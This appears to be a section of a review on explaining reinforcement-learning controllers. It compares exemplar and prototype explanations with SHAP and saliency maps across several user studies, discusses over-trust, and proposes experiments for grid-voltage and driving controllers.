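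The strongest test is whether an operator can notice a problem, work out what is wrong and intervene before any harm occurs. The intervention also changes what the controller does next. Suppose the batteries will be full by noon and the voltage will pass its limit at one o'clock. An operator who realizes this at 12:55 has predicted the failure correctly but can do little about it. A study should therefore record when people act as well as whether they are right.

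Each task tends to favour one kind of explanation. The table lists expectations based on what each explanation contains, and studies have tested only a few of these expectations.

| Task | Explanation it tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Rating the explanation | Whichever looks more familiar, which probably means exemplars when the cases are pictures |
| Predicting the next action | Exemplars if the new situation resembles a cited case, attribution if it differs from the explained situation in one reading |
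| Predicting failure in unfamiliar situations | Exemplars if the controller fails because it has met nothing similar, attribution if it fails because it relies on a misleading input |
| Choosing the better controller | Exemplars that show stretches of behaviour and their results |
| Intervening in time | Whichever the operator can read soon enough, with attribution ahead if the cause is a faulty sensor |

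### Exemplars against no explanation

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, which introduced PW-Net, makes the claim most favourable to exemplars. According to its abstract, PW-Net led to better trust calibration and task performance in a user study than black-box controllers and "standard interpretability approaches". Trust is well calibrated when people rely on the controller where it works and doubt it where it fails.

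The abstract doesn't name the standard approaches or give the size of the advantage. In reinforcement learning, "standard approaches" could mean saliency maps, decision trees or summaries of behaviour. The claim is therefore evidence that PW-Net's exemplars can help people, but not that they help more than SHAP would.

Vamshi and Yang ran a similar study with their automatically selected prototypes. Participants used a five-point scale to rate whether the car would drive safely in each of the 20 scenes described earlier. In the ten familiar scenes, the 25 people who saw prototypes and the 25 without an explanation gave similar ratings. In the ten unfamiliar scenes, where the car failed, the prototype group's ratings were closer to the truth, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety. The prototypes did not raise people's overall confidence.

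An advocate of exemplars would hope for this pattern, because the prototypes made people more cautious only where caution was right. But Vamshi and Yang's account of the study gives no average ratings and no significance test for the difference, so its size and reliability are hard to judge. The prototypes also served as a global explanation, showing how the controller behaves in general, whereas an operator of a deployed wrapper would see which case the controller had matched to the present scene, and how closely.

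It also isn't clear which controller people were judging. Vamshi and Yang say they evaluated the original, pre-trained controller in both kinds of scene for the user study. If the correct answers came from that controller's failures, the prototypes belonged to a wrapper that wasn't driving, so the study tested a post-hoc explanation.

The study provides no evidence about SHAP, because the control group had no explanation. Attributions might have made people just as cautious, for example by giving a large score to a red obstacle that the car had never encountered in training.

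### Recorded behaviour crossed with saliency maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, came closer to comparing the two forms. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. One agent learned from the ordinary game score. Another earned reward only for eating power pills, which let the player eat ghosts. The third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

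The 133 participants watched short videos of each agent. Each video showed five moments from the agent's play, with the ten steps before and after each one. Huber and colleagues varied how the moments were chosen and whether the videos included a saliency map. For half the groups, they picked the moments at random. For the other half, they used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that also avoids showing similar moments twice. It picks moments when the agent's estimated return for its best action is far above the estimate for its second-best, so the choice of action matters. Half of the videos in each set had a saliency map drawn over the game in green. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels.

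People did two tasks. In the first, they described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, such as ghosts or power pills. They gained points for relevant objects and lost points for irrelevant ones. In the second, they saw two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. The correct answer was the agent with the higher average game score. Each correct answer earned a 10-cent bonus, and guessing would be right half the time.

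| What people saw | Chose the better agent | Score for selecting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Selected moments | 70% | 2.50 |
| Selected moments with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Choosing the moments well raised the score for selecting objects, both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). It also raised the share of correct choices between agents by 16 percentage points when people saw no maps (p = 0.014). With maps, the rise was 6 points and could easily be due to chance.

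Adding saliency maps produced no significant improvement on either task. The 11-point rise in correct choices with random moments came closest (p = 0.062). Maps may have harmed performance on the object-selection task, where adding them to random moments halved the score. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved the score, and found p = 0.965. Testing for harm on the same data would have given about p = 0.035. Nobody predicted this effect and it did not appear with selected moments, so it may be due to chance, but the study provides no evidence that heat maps are harmless.

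The maps did seem to help people identify what the agent paid attention to, which is one question attribution is meant to answer. Participants who saw the maps were more likely to write that the agent paid attention to the area around Pacman. With selected moments, the written descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but this difference was also not significant (p = 0.088). Many participants may have ignored the maps, since fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their descriptions mentioned the green highlighting.

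All four groups saw recorded behaviour, and none saw saliency maps alone, because a map has to be drawn on a frame. The study therefore compares better examples with worse ones, and examples with and without maps. It does not show that exemplars beat attribution. With about 33 people per group and three choices each, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 20 percentage points or more in the share of correct choices between agents, so it could have missed a useful effect of the maps. Among the 17 participants with AI training who completed this task, those who saw maps did better than those who did not, but each group had only four or five such participants. Operators who use a display every day might also learn to read it better than people seeing it for the first time.

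The examples were also post-hoc, because the agents never compared their current situation with these recordings. The examples' success suggests that a prototype controller's own cases may not be the best to show for every task. Prototypes chosen to represent common behaviour, like the typical days in the voltage study, can leave out the moments when the controller's choice matters most. A vendor could use typical days to explain individual commands, and separately chosen critical moments to help a buyer choose between two controllers.

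### When saliency maps help

Attribution succeeded more clearly in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, which tested whether people could spot an agent with a bad strategy. Two agents looked nearly identical when playing Breakout, but one had learned to rely on hint pixels that the experimenters had added to the screen to reveal good moves.

The 31 students in the survey first watched videos of both agents without saliency maps, and 67.7% said the overfit agent was attending to the ball. After they watched the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7% said it was attending to the hint pixels. The maps also helped them judge which agent had the more robust strategy.

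An ordinary exemplar probably would not have revealed this fault, because the recorded behaviour looked normal. The same applies to a voltage controller that cuts generation at noon because of a clock signal. Its matched days would all look sensible until a cloudy noon, but an attribution that included the clock could expose the problem straight away.

The survey is still a fairly easy test. People who saw a map with the hint pixels highlighted said that the agent attended to those pixels, so they had read the map correctly, but they didn't have to predict what the agent would do once the hints disappeared. Also, everyone saw the maps on the second viewing, so some of the improvement could come from watching the videos again.

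Results for predicting actions are weaker. Huber and colleagues report that saliency maps gave no clear advantage in two earlier studies of reinforcement-learning agents, one by Iyer and colleagues and one by Anderson and colleagues. Anderson and colleagues also asked people to describe how the agent worked. Saliency maps had a marginal positive effect on these descriptions (p = 0.086), while showing the agent's expected reward split into its sources had a significant one, both alone and combined with the maps.

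*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) compared saliency maps with explanations that use concepts people already know, and the concept-based explanations did better. This suggests that people have trouble turning a highlighted region into a reason. It isn't evidence that exemplars would also do better, because a concept such as "the path is blocked" is not a recorded case.

The more recent *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses a task that depends more on the explanation. People read an explanation of a decision by one of four Ms. Pacman agents, each with a different goal, and try to identify that agent's goal. The study takes 20 game situations, five from each goal, and explains each situation for all four agents, which makes 80 questions. Because the same situation appears with four different correct answers, people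 can't work out the goal from the situation alone, whereas in Vamshi and Yang's study they could tell the answer from the look of a scene.

Of the four explanations tested there, the saliency map and the description in words cover only the next action, while the other two cover future steps. A goal usually becomes visible over many steps, so the task favours those two. If one of them did better than the saliency map, the cause could be its longer time span rather than how it presents information.

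None of these comparisons showed one group the exemplars a controller had used and another group SHAP scores for the same controller. The only possible exception is the original PW-Net study, whose "standard approaches" are unnamed. A vendor who claims that user studies show that exemplars are better than SHAP for controllers should therefore be able to name the study and its comparison group.

### A driver who has to act

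Most studies test only whether people can predict the controller's behaviour, because letting them intervene is expensive and can be dangerous. Kenny went further by putting CW-Net, the concept-based wrapper, in a real self-driving car with a person behind the wheel. The explanations helped the driver understand the car, predict its behaviour better and adjust their own accordingly. An online study with 100 people also tested how well explanations help them predict what the car will do.

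This is evidence that an explanation built into a controller can support timely supervision, but it doesn't show whether recorded cases would do the same. A driver may have only a second or two to react, which is enough to read a word such as "cyclist" but perhaps not to compare two street scenes. The operator of the voltage network has 15 minutes between commands and could study a matched day or a list of scores in that time.

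A similar test for the voltage controller could use the simulator. Operators would watch a sped-up simulated day and could override any command. The experimenter would introduce a faulty meter on some days and a cable failure on others, leaving most days normal, and would measure how many voltage violations each group prevented, how early it acted, and how often it overrode a command that was fine. Attribution should help more on days with a faulty meter, because it points to a reading. During a cable failure, operators should benefit more from seeing similarities to recorded days, provided the encoder places the failure far from every ordinary day.

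### Both forms side by side, outside control

Researchers have compared exemplars with feature attribution directly, but mostly for classifiers or other systems that give one answer at a time. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, included both in a study of 286 people. A virtual agent suggested answers as participants worked through multiple-choice questions about short descriptions of imaginary people. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The case-based group saw three earlier examples with their answers, and the feature-importance group saw a relevance score for each feature of the description.

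The agent's suggestions were the same in every group, so the study avoids the usual problem of comparing explanations of different models. But the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the results concern the form of an explanation, not whether built-in exemplars are more faithful.

| | Rated explainability (standard deviation) | Rated trust (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 172 (18.3) | 66.2 (7.5) |
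| Feature importance | 167 (30.3) | 61.8 (11.1) |
| No explanation | 158 (35.3) | 63.1 (12.1) |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time taken, trust or how often they followed the agent's suggestions. Cases and feature importance both got significantly higher explainability ratings than a table of answer probabilities, but their ratings did not differ significantly from each other.

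The explainability ratings for cases and feature importance differ by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 390 people per group, and Silva and colleagues had about 36, so the result is compatible with a small advantage for either form. But if exemplars or feature scores had made people much better at the task, a study of this size would probably have shown it.

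People who found the agent more explainable also tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between rated explainability and accuracy was only 0.15, so each accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. A vendor could get customers to trust an agent much more by making its explanations more pleasant to read, while hardly changing how good the customers' decisions are.

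Hase and Bansal's results for classifiers are more mixed. LIME helped people predict outputs on tabular data, while prototypes helped with edited inputs. The LIME result may not carry over to a voltage controller, even though the controller's inputs are also a table. Its readings form a sequence in which its commands affect later readings, whereas the rows of a classifier's table don't affect each other. The study is a good reason to test both tasks, but not a guide to which explanation will do better.

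Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) tested combining recorded cases with feature highlighting in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*. They showed 163 participants cases that explained an image classifier's decisions, with or without highlighting of the features that linked the case to the new image. When the classification was ambiguous, cases with highlighting gave people a better-calibrated sense of whether it was correct, but cases without highlighting did not.

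This fits the low ratings that people gave to prototype matches in Davoodi and colleagues' study, described in the previous section. People need to know what a case and the present situation have in common, and attribution applied to the similarity can show them. A buyer who chooses between exemplars and attribution may miss a more useful product that combines them, though none of these studies tested the combination on a controller.

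### When an explanation makes people trust too much

An explanation can also make people accept a command they should have rejected. In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues found that explanations led people to believe a classifier's incorrect predictions. This happened with both heat maps and prototypes, so building the prototypes into the model did not prevent it.

Average accuracy can hide this harm. In a hypothetical example, a controller sends 1,000 commands, 50 of them bad, and an operator reviews every one.

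| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good commands accepted | 855 of 950 (90%) | 931 of 950 (98%) |
| Bad commands rejected | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Correct decisions in total | 875 (87.5%) | 941 (94.1%) |

The operator makes more correct decisions with the explanation but catches only half as many bad commands. On a network where a missed fault does far more harm than an unnecessary override, the explanation makes supervision worse. A study should therefore report acceptance rates for good and bad commands separately.

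Silva and colleagues measured separately how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice, and found that no explanation significantly changed either rate. They say this corroborates an earlier finding by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that explanations alone don't reduce over-reliance. But they also describe people in the earlier study as more likely to agree with a decision-making tool that gave explanations, even when it was wrong, whereas their own study found no significant difference.

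The difference may be due to feedback. After every question, Silva and colleagues showed participants the correct answer and their running score. The agent was wrong in 6 of 20 questions, including once in the practice round, so everyone soon learned to check its advice. A grid operator usually gets no such correction. If a command is slightly worse than it should be, the voltage may stay within its limits and nobody will notice. Over-trust is more likely to develop there than in an experiment that marks every answer.

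The explanations in Silva and colleagues' study also always supported the agent's suggestion, even when it was wrong. A prototype controller might do better, since a visibly absurd match may warn the operator of a bad command, but it might do worse if the match looks convincing. For example, a wrapper that matches a failed sensor's readings to a sunny day will display a recording of a real sunny day, and the operator will see nothing wrong with it. An attribution can mislead in the same way by giving a high score to a voltage that operators expect to matter.

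An experimenter can find out how often each case occurs by recording the controller's bad commands and showing each one to operators with its real explanation. If exemplars warn operators, operators should reject more bad commands when the match is poor than when it is plausible. Showing the similarity as a number next to the exemplar may help, but only if operators have learned which values are low.

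### Models as stand-ins for people

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers train a model to take the participant's place. This model receives the information a person would see, including the explanation, and learns to do the person's task. If it does better with one explanation than with another, the researchers take this as a sign that the first contains more useful information.

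*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) applies this approach to an earlier human study of saliency maps for a dog-breed classifier. The judge had to detect whether the classifier had learned from mislabeled images. It could do so from the classifier's prediction alone. When the judge received saliency maps instead, its accuracy was only 50% to 65%, and changing its network didn't fix this. The researchers also inspected the maps and found no obvious reason why they would help.

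Trying several networks and looking at the maps were both necessary, because a judge can fail either when the explanation lacks the information or when the judge can't extract it. A person who knows what a dog looks like might see something in a map that a small network misses.

*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) uses a judge in a sequential problem where policies choose treatments for patients. The judge was about 70% accurate when given the six features with the highest SHAP values, and more accurate when given evidence selected through a debate, in which two agents argue for different decisions by pointing to facts about the patient.

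SHAP did poorly at that task, but the task favors debate. Debaters choose evidence for its effect on the judge, while SHAP scores measure which inputs moved a model's output, whether or not they would convince anyone. Neither kind of evidence was a recorded case, so the result does not support using exemplars either.

A judge can also succeed in ways that people can't. If the task is to predict a command from its SHAP scores, a judge will soon learn to add the scores to the baseline, and can reach perfect accuracy without learning which voltage matters. Shuffling the scores among the inputs would not reveal this, because the total stays the same. The judge needs questions about new situations for the same reason people do.

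Even a well-designed judge can't show whether an operator would notice a low similarity at the end of a night shift, read seven scores before the next command, or trust a familiar-looking day too much. A judge doesn't tire, and any prior beliefs it has about power networks come from its training. It is best used before a human study. If several different judges learn nothing from an explanation, researchers should find out why before paying people to read it.
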